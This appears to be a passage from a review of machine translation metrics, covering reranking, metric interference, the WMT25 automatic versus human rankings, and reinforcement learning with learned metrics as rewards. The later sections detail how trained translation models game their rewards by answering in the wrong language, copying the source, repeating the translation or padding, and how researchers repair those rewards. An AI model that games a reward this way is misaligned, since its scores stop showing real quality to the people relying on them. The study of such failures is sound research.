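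The same model of metric errors explains why this works. If K metrics have errors with standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging eight metrics whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of the error from σ to 0.75σ. Two closely related metrics with ρ = 0.9 reduce it only to 0.97σ. Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between metrics, so even an unlimited number with ρ = 0.5 would leave 0.71σ.

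The human ratings fit this prediction. Using MetricX-QE to shortlist 32 candidates for MBR decoding with MetricX gave a score of 1.53 points, no better than greedy decoding. The same two-step procedure with a wider range of learned metrics improved the score to 1.27. The gain did not depend on lexical metrics, since the average-rank method still scored 1.28 without them. Kovacs and colleagues likewise attribute the improvement to the metrics' different biases.

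### Reranking up to 1,024 candidates (2025)

A later study found more favourable results for selection by a single metric. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 1,024 translations per source from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, and used the 2022 CometKiwi model to select among them. For English–Japanese, four bilingual raters scored 50 segments per model by ESA, where 100 is best.

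| Model size (billion parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7 | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
| 14 | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32 | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72 | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |

The human references scored 73.49. The gains shrink as the models get better, which agrees with the explanation Kovacs and colleagues give for their results. But here, unlike in their results, the gain is still positive for the strongest model.

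The two studies used different baselines. A single random sample can contain an unlucky word that greedy decoding would avoid, so some of the gain may only make up for the randomness of sampling. Fifty segments is also a small sample, and the raters scored the 7-billion model's single samples slightly below the 3-billion model's, probably by chance. The results are good evidence that CometKiwi can find much better translations among a weak model's samples, but they do not establish that it would beat greedy decoding with a strong model.

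The results for English–Icelandic were very different. As the number of candidates grew, BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for all but the largest model, while every learned metric rose, including xCOMET, MetricX and COMET-22, which had a human reference to compare with. Tan and colleagues traced the problem to translations that slipped into other languages, especially Chinese. For one sentence about prison oversight, a single sample was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.298. The highest-scoring of 1,024 samples received 0.804 and was entirely in Chinese apart from its opening word, "Af".

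CometKiwi receives no information about the target language, but the reference-based metrics were given an Icelandic reference and their scores still rose. This is a particularly clear case of a shared flaw, and averaging the metrics' ranks would not have removed it. The language identification check that Zouhar and colleagues recommend would probably have rejected the Chinese text.

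## Disagreement in ordinary systems and in the WMT rankings (2025 to 2026)

In the selection experiments above, the researchers knew which metric had chosen each translation. With a published system, this is often unclear. Its developers may have used one metric to filter the training data, another as a training goal and a third to choose among candidates, and then reported scores from a related metric. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

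Normally, a metric M scores a system's translation h(x) of a source x against a reference r:

q = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, a metric M′ has already influenced the translation:

q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ is either M itself or a metric that shares some of M's errors. The interference is direct if M′ chooses among finished candidates, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect if M′ changes the model's weights, by selecting the training data or by serving as the objective for further tuning. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more. They tested MBR decoding and data filtering, but not tuning.

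### COMET against chrF on single sentences

For the direct case they used Tower-v2-7B, a translation model from Unbabel, where all four researchers work. It generated 20 candidates for each source sentence in the WMT 2023 test sets for English–German and English–Chinese, in both directions. The table gives average scores for English into Chinese. All scores are multiplied by 100 except MetricX, for which lower is better.

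| Selected by | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| COMET-22 | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |

Selecting by COMET or BLEURT raised scores on nearly every learned metric and lowered them on both lexical metrics. The only exceptions among the learned metrics were COMET and BLEURT themselves, which each fell slightly when the other was used for selection. In the other three translation directions, selecting by either one raised both.

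Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET and chrF sentence by sentence. They first compared greedy translations from the 7-billion-parameter model with those from its 70-billion-parameter version, none of which had been selected by a metric. COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better for over 70% of the sentences. When they compared the 7-billion model's greedy translations with those COMET had selected from the model's 20 candidates, the metrics agreed on about 63% of the sentences, but on about 33% COMET rose while chrF did not.

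Total disagreement therefore grew only moderately, from under 30% to about 37%. Its direction changed more, with nearly all of it now favouring COMET. Some of this is unavoidable when translations are selected by COMET score, because few of them will score lower on COMET than the greedy translation, so when the two metrics disagree about a sentence, the COMET score will almost always be the one that rose.

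The size of the shift matters more in practice. Sentences whose chrF score stayed the same gained almost 2 COMET points on average. According to an earlier study of how COMET differences relate to human preferences, people would prefer a system with a lead of that size about 95% of the time. That estimate assumes no optimisation for COMET, so it does not apply here.

The 33% is not a rate of bad translations, because chrF can give a good translation a low score because of its wording, as BLEU did in the 2021 study of MBR decoding. Pombal and colleagues concede that lexical metrics may be biased against translations selected by a learned metric, and they leave separating this bias from real losses in quality to later work.

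They therefore repeated the comparison with human scores, using English–Chinese data from WMT 2024. GPT-4 represented a system without interference, and Tower-v2-70B with COMET-based MBR decoding represented a system with it. They compared both with the same four systems, none of which had used COMET. For the same difference in human score, Tower had a larger advantage in COMET than GPT-4 did, so COMET overrated Tower relative to human scores too. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with chrF, but it is less well controlled because GPT-4 and Tower are different models, and some of the gap could come from something other than the selection.

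### Filtering the training data

For the indirect case, Pombal and colleagues trained small translation models based on Google's Gemma, with about 2 billion parameters. They trained each model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One set was random, and the others contained the pairs that scored highest on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, all used without a reference. Any two of the metric-selected sets shared at most about 3% of their combined sentence pairs.

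In English–Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected, but filtering mostly raised scores across the metrics. Training on CometKiwi's selection raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57, BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16, and all seven learned scores. By contrast, MBR decoding with a learned metric had always lowered the lexical scores.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that metrics prefer systems trained on data they selected, but their results for the other three directions give this little support. From German and from Chinese into English, the model trained on CometKiwi's data scored best on every metric, including xCOMET and MetricX. This suggests that CometKiwi picked better data. Filtering can also go wrong. For English–German, training on xCOMET's selection lowered chrF from 50.75 to 39.61 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46, while xCOMET's own reference-free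 score rose from 61.23 to 63.00. Nobody rated any of these translations by hand, so the evidence for the milder effect of filtering rests entirely on agreement among metrics.

### Large language models as judges

One possible solution is to evaluate with a large language model (LLM) given instructions for grading translations. Such LLM judges are built differently from COMET and might not share its errors. But they can also be used to select translations, and Pombal and colleagues tested this by using two open judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, for MBR decoding from Chinese into English. Higher scores are better in every column, including InstructScore's negative ones.

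| Selected by | chrF | COMET-22 | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET-22 | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

When one judge was used for selection, its own score rose far more than the other judge's, while COMET and chrF fell. The other judge's score still rose a little each time, so a developer who selected with one judge and checked with the other would have seen an improvement. There are no human ratings here either, but COMET and chrF are very different kinds of metric. Both judges are fairly small models by current standards, and a stronger one might select better.

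### MintAdjust

If a metric's score is inflated, its normal relationship to other metrics might be used to correct it. MintAdjust, which Pombal and colleagues propose, works in two steps. First, a regression model learns to predict the COMET score of a translation from its scores on other metrics, using only translations that COMET had no part in selecting:

COMET ≈ f(chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX)

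For a system that did use COMET, the program then replaces the actual COMET score with the prediction of f. Suppose that greedy translations with a certain combination of the four scores usually get 0.87 from COMET. If a translation selected by COMET has the same combination but a COMET score of 0.90, its adjusted score is 0.87. The method needs no human ratings. However, selection by COMET also inflates the scores from the learned metrics among the inputs, though less than it inflates COMET scores. Pombal and colleagues hope that using several metrics reduces this bias.

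They tested MintAdjust on the WMT 2024 submissions in 11 language pairs. The affected system was Tower-v2 with MBR decoding. Human raters had not fully confirmed its lead in the automatic rankings. They trained f, a random forest (an average of many small decision trees), on Tower-v2's greedy translations.

One measure of success was soft pairwise accuracy, which looks at every pair consisting of Tower and another system:

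accuracy = average of 1 − |p_h − p_m|

p_h and p_m are the p-values for one system being better than the other, calculated from the human ratings and the metric's scores respectively. To do well, a metric has to rank the two systems correctly, with a p-value about the same as the human one. The other measure was the percentage of individual translation pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the raters. When the raters gave both translations the same score, the metric must also score them equally. Metrics rarely do, which keeps these percentages low. "Strong rivals" are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

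| Metric | Systems, all rivals (%) | Systems, strong rivals (%) | Sentences, all rivals (%) | Sentences, strong rivals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 (used for selection) | 82.77 | 67.75 | 49.55 | 44.58 |
| xCOMET | 81.99 | 64.76 | 49.68 | 45.10 |
| MetricX | 82.19 | 65.22 | 48.68 | 43.85 |
| Scaled average of several metrics | 81.90 | 67.57 | 49.78 | 45.09 |
| MintAdjust | 82.78 | 68.46 | 49.56 | 45.51 |

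MintAdjust has the best average in three of the four columns, but across all rival systems it beats the uncorrected COMET score by only 0.01 points. The gain against strong rivals is larger, though still under one point. For English–Ukrainian, MintAdjust ranks systems much less accurately than COMET (71.54% against 81.38%), while CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX all reach 82.66%. For English–Japanese, it improves on COMET (60.23% against 54.77%), but plain chrF does better than either, at 76.55%. Each language pair has only 10 to 18 comparisons involving Tower, so one confident error can lower a metric's score by up to 10 points.

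Other versions did better. The best used only reference-based metrics as inputs, learned from all the other systems' translations and reached 86.56%. Pombal and colleagues found that version by trying several on the same test data, so a new test set might give a smaller gain. They also cite Tower-v2 as an example of filtering training data with a metric, so a metric may have influenced even its greedy translations.

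The results for xCOMET and MetricX are more informative than MintAdjust's small lead. Neither of these held-out metrics ranked systems more accurately than COMET, even though Tower's translations were selected using COMET.

### The WMT25 rankings

The organisers of WMT rank dozens of systems each year, most of them built by other teams. In August 2025, before the human evaluation, they released an automatic ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that it might favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding. They also knew that some teams had trained on metrics used in the ranking.

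The ranking, called AutoRank, combined five scores. Three came from the learned metrics MetricX-24, xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. The other two came from GEMBA-ESA, which prompts an LLM to mark errors and give a score without a reference, run once with GPT-4.1 and once with Cohere's Command A. The organisers included the LLM judges to reduce the bias towards systems that use reranking, and the prompt names the target language so that fluent text in the wrong language doesn't score well. But some teams had already used GEMBA-ESA as a training reward.

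For each metric, AutoRank converts a system's average score to

z = (score − median) / (best score − 25th percentile)

It then averages the five z values and rescales the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems. The formula keeps very bad systems from distorting the scale, but a system with an inflated top score can still distort it. Suppose a metric's scores have a median of 0.50 and a 25th percentile of 0.45, and the two best systems score 0.60 and 0.58. Their z values are 0.67 and 0.53. If the leader's score is inflated to 0.80, the z values become 0.86 and 0.23, so the runner-up's z value falls by more than half even though its score hasn't changed.

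Human raters produced the official ranking in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), using ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, had led the automatic ranking in 15 of the 16 pairs. The human raters placed it first among the machine systems only for English–Korean, and its median place in those 15 pairs was fourth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. The table shows some of the systems whose rank changed, counting only the 18 machine systems that people rated in each pair.

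| Target language (from English) | System | AutoRank place | Human place | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 12 (tied) | −11 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 2 | +13 |
| Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| Japanese | In2x | 2 | 12 | −10 |
| Japanese | Mistral-Medium | 10 | 3 | +7 |
| Chinese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 2 | −1 |
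| Chinese | Claude 4 | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| Italian | Laniqo | 10 | 18 | −8 |

The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained it with two rewards: a larger version of xCOMET, and GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. Both closely resemble components of AutoRank, and the organisers suggest this may explain the drop. In2x and Laniqo used MBR decoding, and Laniqo also used QE. In the English–Czech results, Laniqo had the second-highest xCOMET score of all the systems but ranked 17th of 19 in the human evaluation.

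Systems that used metrics did not always fall, however. Algharb used MBR decoding and QE and rose from fourth to first for English–Chinese and from seventh to second for English–Japanese. Shy-hunyuan-MT also remained the best system in 10 language pairs among openly released models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its training may well have improved its translations, since the human ranking indicates only that AutoRank overstated their quality.

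### Other reasons for the changes in rank

The largest rank changes are in Egyptian Arabic, probably because of an old weakness in the metrics. According to Kocmi and colleagues, many systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of Egyptian. Metrics that don't take the requested language as input probably won't detect this. The table shows the five components of AutoRank beside the human scores, with MetricX again as an error score.

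| System | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | GEMBA, GPT-4.1 | GEMBA, Command A | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | 5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 7.8 | 84.1 | 78.4 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 74.0 |

All three learned metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT well ahead. GPT-4.1 as a judge put it behind, and the judge's top five systems were the five that the human raters preferred. GPT-4.1 may be biased towards its own translations, but that would not explain why it also rated Command A's and Gemini's highly. It still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 points, while the human raters gave it 3.2. GPT-4.1 and Command A helped as judges, but they supplied only two of the five scores, and Command A was less accurate.

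English–Czech shows the same split on a smaller scale. Both judges scored Gemini slightly above Shy-hunyuan-MT, as the human raters did, while all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher. The components also disagreed on individual paragraphs. For each metric, the organisers sorted the systems' translations of each paragraph into ten equal groups, from worst to best. In 24% of cases, the metrics' placements of a translation differed by six groups or more. In the most common serious disagreement, xCOMET placed a translation highest of all the metrics and GEMBA with Command A placed it lowest.

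Some systems dropped for reasons unrelated to optimisation. UvA-MT fell from fifth to twelfth for English–Serbian. The task required Cyrillic script, but nearly 96% of the words in its output were in the Latin alphabet, which Serbian also uses. Some raters marked every word as an error, and their scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90. Raters also disagreed about ordinary quality. On segments scored by every rater, the average correlation between two raters was only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese. Averaging over almost 400 ratings per system removes much of this noise, but a difference of one or two places often means little. For English–Italian, for example, Shy-hunyuan-MT came fourth, but its ratings were not reliably different from those of the top three.

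The organisers couldn't afford to have people rate every system, so they also used AutoRank to choose which ones the raters saw. For Egyptian Arabic, Command A was the last of the larger models to qualify, with an AutoRank of 8.3. AyaExpanse-32B was excluded with 8.4. A slightly stronger bias would have excluded Command A, which the raters placed second, and its automatic rank would have become its official result.

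### WMT26 and the move to LLM judges

WMT (2026) announced that it would release no preliminary automatic results for the 2026 task and that people would rate all submitted systems except obviously broken ones. The 2026 task therefore has no counterpart to the automatic ranking of August 2025. The raters were to use contrastive evaluation, which compares competing translations directly. The conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists the resulting paper as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

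Some developers have stopped relying on learned metrics for their main results. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, both in published work and in the company's own tests. The company evaluated its model on the WMT26 test set with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged accuracy and fluency separately without a reference. *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes another LLM-based evaluator, TransRubric, which its developers use to assess translation models. In a comparison with ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English, TransRubric scored 59.91%, while the annotators averaged 54.7% and only three of them scored higher than TransRubric.

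The evidence supports using LLM judges to rank systems more than it supports using them to choose translations. On the WMT25 data, Lavie and colleagues found that large LLMs did well at the system level, but standard reference-based metrics beat them on individual segments. MBR decoding and QE reranking depend on these segment-level judgements. If developers start selecting or training with the new judges, the judges' scores will be open to the same interference, as the experiments with Prometheus 2 and InstructScore indicate.

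## Learned metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning (2024 to 2026)

Shy-hunyuan-MT, trained with two metrics as rewards, produced good translations, though its automatic ranking overstated their quality. In other training runs that used metrics as rewards, models stopped translating and copied the source or answered in another language, because the metric scored such text highly. The outcome depends heavily on what the reward includes besides the metric.

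### From a score to an update

Most recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method first applied to mathematical reasoning. For each source sentence, the language model samples a group of translations, and the metric gives each translation k a reward r_k. The translation's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

A_k = (r_k − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

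As in minimum risk training, an above-average reward makes a translation more probable and a below-average one makes it less probable. Take the Portuguese question about delivery again, with invented rewards from a QE metric that overrates copies of the source:

| Sampled output | Reward | Advantage | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be delivered within 10 to 15 minutes? | 0.81 | −0.65 | falls |
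| Can it be delivered in 10 to 15 minutes? | 0.80 | −0.97 | falls |
| Can you send it for 10 to 15 minutes? | 0.83 | 0 | gets no push |
| Pode ser entregue dentro de 10 a 15 minutos? | 0.88 | +1.62 | rises |

The average is 0.83 and the standard deviation 0.031. Both correct translations lose probability and the untranslated question gains it. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the advantages would be the same if the four rewards were ten times closer together. A scoring error of 0.001, like the one that put a false statement about stock ahead of a correct translation, can therefore cause a full-sized update when the other scores in the group are equally close.

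The quantity that GRPO maximises limits the size of each step:

J = average over the group of min(ρ_k · A_k, clip(ρ_k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_k) − β · D

Here ρ_k is the translation's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Once a good translation's probability has risen by a fraction ε, often 0.2, raising it further in the same step does not increase the objective. D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Clipping slows the model's changes without altering what the reward favors, and several of the studies below use a very small β or none.

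Repeated updates can find flaws in a metric that a single selection misses, because they change how often the model produces text that the metric overrates. Suppose a model answers in the wrong language once in 1,000 samples. A program that picks the best of eight samples would encounter such an answer for about 0.8% of sentences, and that share would not grow. A training run with eight samples for each of 254,000 sentences would encounter about 2,000 such answers. Each time the metric overrates one, the model becomes more likely to produce another, so later samples contain more of them. Nine doublings would raise the share of wrong-language answers from 0.1% to over half. Updates from unrelated sentences also reinforce each other, as they probably did with BLEURT's German hotel review.

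### Wrong languages, paraphrases and padding

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024), Zhiwei He and colleagues trained translation models with a QE metric as the reward. The reward kept rising while the translations got worse. To fix this, they added hand-written rules that detect obvious errors and lower the reward for them.

*Mending the Holes* (March 2026), from a group at Carnegie Mellon University, builds on that work. The group wanted to improve translation for languages with few existing translations to learn from, so its reward had to work without references. It used MetricX-24 in reference-free mode and reversed the sign, so that 0 is the best score and −25 the worst. After training on this reward alone, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model for about 100 languages, answered in the wrong language 92.43% of the time, up from 7.67%.

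The group published examples of the outputs behind such failures. For an English sentence about the safety of gymnastics, which the model should have translated into Chinese, the scores were as follows, with xCOMET multiplied by 100:

| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese translation, written out twice | 89.97 | −2.91 |
| A Korean translation | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | 99.19 | −3.08 |
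| A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes' worries | 81.06 | −2.05 |

The paper gives the paraphrase's xCOMET score as −99.19, but xCOMET has no negative scores, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint. The two metrics differ on which output is best and which is worst, but both score all four as fairly good translations. In another example, an English paraphrase of an English sentence about a doorbell company got a near-perfect −0.66 from MetricX.

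The group doesn't report scores for correct translations alongside these, so the examples alone don't show that bad outputs would score higher than correct ones. The training run does show this, at least for outputs in the wrong language. Juraska and colleagues had already trained MetricX-24 on artificial translations with too much or too little content, but that evidently wasn't enough to protect it here.

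Writing the translation twice works because MetricX and xCOMET process the candidate and the reference, if there is one, as a single input text. A repeated translation therefore looks like a candidate followed by a perfectly matching reference. A Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters ended up repeating the translation in 100% of its outputs, while the larger models in the study never did.

### A reward with a language check and word alignment

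The group's remedy, called WALAR, adds two checks to the metric. For a source x and a translation y, the reward is

r(x, y) = −25 if y is in the wrong language

r(x, y) = MetricX(x, y) + 20 · F1(x, y′) otherwise

A program called GlotLID identifies the language. F1 measures how well the words of the two texts match. To calculate it, a multilingual language model turns every word into a vector, and two words count as aligned if their vectors are similar enough in both directions. The formula is the one that Amrhein and Sennrich used for matching numbers, where a is now the number of aligned pairs, m the number of words in the source and n the number in the translation:

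F1 = 2a / (m + n)

Suppose a ten-word source has a ten-word translation with nine aligned pairs. F1 is 0.9 and adds 18 points to the reward. Adding ten words with no counterpart in the source would lower F1 to 0.6 and its contribution to 12 points. Leaving out half of the content would also reduce that contribution by several points.

The alignment score also has a loophole, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. In early trials, the group saw a risk that models would mix source words into their translations, and GlotLID often failed to detect such mixtures. WALAR therefore uses a second program to find passages in another language and removes them before calculating F1, so y′ in the formula is the translation without those passages.

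The group trained LLaMAX on 254,000 sentences covering 1,016 language directions and then removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The table gives average scores for translation out of and into seven languages. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on pieces of words, so it works for any script. In the xCOMET figures, every translation in the wrong language scores 0.

| Reward | spBLEU, out of / into | xCOMET, out of / into | Wrong language (%) | Average length (tokens) |
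|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.73 / 18.81 | 65.73 / 69.46 | 7.67 | 83.0 |
| MetricX only | 1.47 / 3.27 | 0.01 / 0.13 | 92.43 | 40.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 / 13.71 | 70.84 / 72.95 | 3.96 | 79.1 |
| WALAR | 18.11 / 20.87 | 70.25 / 72.43 | 4.44 | 65.2 |

The language check alone repairs most of the damage. The 4% wrong-language figures are not fully independent evidence, because GlotLID also supplied part of the reward, but spBLEU could hardly have recovered if the output were still in the wrong language.

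Whether word alignment helps depends on the held-out metric. The paper's text describes WALAR as best on both spBLEU and xCOMET, but its figures put the version without word alignment slightly ahead on xCOMET. On spBLEU, that version is well below even the untrained model. Translation lengths support the spBLEU result, since the human references average 62 tokens and only WALAR comes close to that. The untrained model's translations were already the longest, so training did not introduce the padding.

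The weight of 20 reflects the same choice. The group picked 20 because it trusted spBLEU more for languages with little data and suspected that training had inflated the learned metrics. On a separate set of sentences, raising the weight from 0 to 20 raised spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but made MetricX steadily worse, apart from one tiny reversal. xCOMET peaked at a weight of 5, where spBLEU had already reached 18.32. Nobody has asked human raters to compare the weights.

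### What human readers preferred

Native speakers compared translations by the original LLaMAX with those of the version trained on WALAR's complete reward, without knowing which was which. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%, and called the two equal in 34%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. A learned metric can therefore be part of a reward that improves translations as judged by people.

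This comparison covers only two language directions, whereas the automatic evaluation covers 1,414. It tests all the components together, so it can't show whether word alignment adds anything to the language check. The original model was also weak in many of these languages, so it had more room to improve than a strong model would.

Automatic evaluation on a larger scale gave similar results. LLaMAX's average score from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in the reward, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100 after training. Translations in the wrong language again got the lowest possible score, but having fewer of them could explain at most about a third of the gain. In two other models, spBLEU rose by 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B and about 1 point for TranslateGemma-4B. Even after training, LLaMAX was well behind NLLB, an older and much smaller translation model, on spBLEU (19.49 against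 24.32), but not well behind on xCOMET.

The group also compared reinforcement learning, which updates the model repeatedly, with a single round of selection. For the latter, it sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward, and fine-tuned LLaMAX on the results. This raised spBLEU from 17.27 to 18.82 and xCOMET from 64.97 to 67.27, while reinforcement learning reached 19.49 and 71.34. Stronger optimization makes flaws in a reward more dangerous, but with this repaired reward it also produced larger gains.

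### When xCOMET rewarded copying the source

Copying can also appear when translation is only an intermediate step. In *TAPO* (2026), Huang, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems in many languages. The model translates each problem into English, then solves it in English. One reward depends on the final answer and another on the translation. The group tried chrF++, xCOMET and CometKiwi as the translation reward in separate runs.

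To keep the two rewards from interfering with each other, the method calculates a separate advantage for each part of the output. The words of the translation receive

A = 0.25 · A_translation + 0.75 · A_answer

The second term was also supposed to discourage reward hacking, since a useless translation should make the problem harder to solve. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not part of any reward, then rated the translations from 0 to 100. The table gives some of the results for Qwen.

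| Translation reward | German | Spanish | French | Swahili | Bengali | Thai | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.07 | 87.30 | 85.89 | 7.72 | 58.60 | 77.68 | 67.42 |
| None, answer only | 82.69 | 86.76 | 85.89 | 19.94 | 62.59 | 79.09 | 70.12 |
| xCOMET | 51.49 | 51.52 | 54.85 | 0.00 | 70.88 | 82.71 | 61.04 |
| CometKiwi | 85.82 | 89.02 | 87.21 | 30.03 | 67.06 | 80.96 | 73.87 |
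| chrF++ | 87.47 | 89.83 | 87.11 | 29.29 | 68.89 | 82.70 | 74.64 |

With xCOMET as the reward, the model often copied the problem instead of translating it, exploiting a weakness that *Remedy-R* had also reported. The scores collapsed in German, Spanish, French and Swahili, the only four of the ten languages that use the Latin alphabet. Of these four, only Swahili was in Qwen's training data. The model seems to have learned to copy in Swahili and then done the same in the other languages that share its script, although Huang and colleagues don't test this.

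Answer accuracy barely reflected the translation failure. Gemini scored the xCOMET-trained model's Swahili translations 0.00, yet that model solved 45.3% of the Swahili problems, compared with 40.9% for the model trained on answers alone. A model can evidently solve a problem from a copy of it, so rewarding correct answers did not ensure good translations.

Llama did not start copying. With xCOMET as the reward, its average rating rose from 66.00 to 77.76, slightly more than with CometKiwi (77.27). Since the same metric and method damaged the other model, a successful run with one model is weak evidence that a metric will be safe with another. Huang and colleagues conclude that CometKiwi is more robust against reward hacking, which is consistent with their results for both models. But CometKiwi also gave a high score to Chinese text in the English–Icelandic reranking experiment. All translations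 in the mathematics experiment were into English, so CometKiwi may have had less opportunity to fail there.

### Two rewards with unequal spread

Adding a second reward to constrain the first is a common precaution, and it had worked for Yan and colleagues. It can also backfire. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained models to produce translations that were both accurate, as measured by BLEURT, and easy to read, as measured by an automatic readability score. Ordinary GRPO adds up the rewards before calculating the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and reward i has standard deviation σ_i, its correlation with the advantage is

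σ_i / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the summed reward are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

In English–Chinese training with Llama 3.2, the readability score varied more than BLEURT did and dominated the updates. The model learned to score well on readability by not writing Chinese. The table also shows the results when Ichihara and colleagues gave non-Chinese text a very bad readability score. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the original one, considering both accuracy and readability.

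| Training | Non-Chinese output (%) | BLEURT | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 0.69 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 68.7 | 0.62 | 33.2 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6 | 0.71 | 71.7 |
| GRPO with language penalty | 1.2 | 0.70 | 71.5 |
| MO-GRPO with language penalty | 0.6 | 0.71 | 74.0 |

The readability reward failed here, not BLEURT, the learned translation metric. BLEURT scores fell as the output switched language, but too little to offset the higher readability scores in the summed reward. In an English–Japanese example, an English paraphrase of the source scored 0.99 for Japanese readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, while a Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69. BLEURT ranked the two correctly, but the paraphrase had the higher total, 1.56 to 1.09.

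Adding a language penalty to ordinary GRPO helped about as much as using the new normalisation without a penalty. The penalty is simpler, but someone has to know about the flaw before writing it. Normalisation doesn't require knowing about the flaw, though it helps only if at least one of the rewards is lower for the bad text. Ichihara and colleagues had no human ratings. They also note that equal weights are inappropriate when one goal matters more than another or one reward is less reliable.

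Using more samples per source also didn't make a bad reward safer in the MO-GRPO experiments. As the number rose from two to six in English–Japanese training, ordinary GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87, while its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. MO-GRPO kept BLEURT at 0.68 or 0.69.

### Retraining the reward model against the translator

These repairs all leave the metric unchanged. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead retrains the reward model as the translator changes. The researchers, at the video company Bilibili, wanted to translate informal Chinese subtitles into English. Their 72-billion-parameter reward model learned to score GPT-4o's translations above those of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they wanted to improve. It is not a metric in the usual sense, because it did not learn from human ratings.

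This reward model told the two apart with 99.5% accuracy. When Li and colleagues used it in GRPO, the reward rose steadily, but the translator began adding content that was not in the source. As judged by GPT-4o, the gap between the model's translations and the strong ones narrowed and then widened. The final model did worse than one trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations of the same texts.

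The high accuracy was no protection because the reward model had only seen bad translations from the original Qwen model. As training changed the translator, its mistakes changed too, and the reward model had never learned to mark down the new ones. RIVAL therefore alternates between two steps:

1. The reward model learns to widen the gap between the strong translations and the current translator's output, with some output from earlier rounds mixed in.
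2. The translator learns to raise its score under the updated reward model.

The table shows the results on subtitles. GPT-4o scored accuracy, completeness, coherence and consistency of style from 1 to 4.

| Model | Accuracy | Average of the four criteria | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
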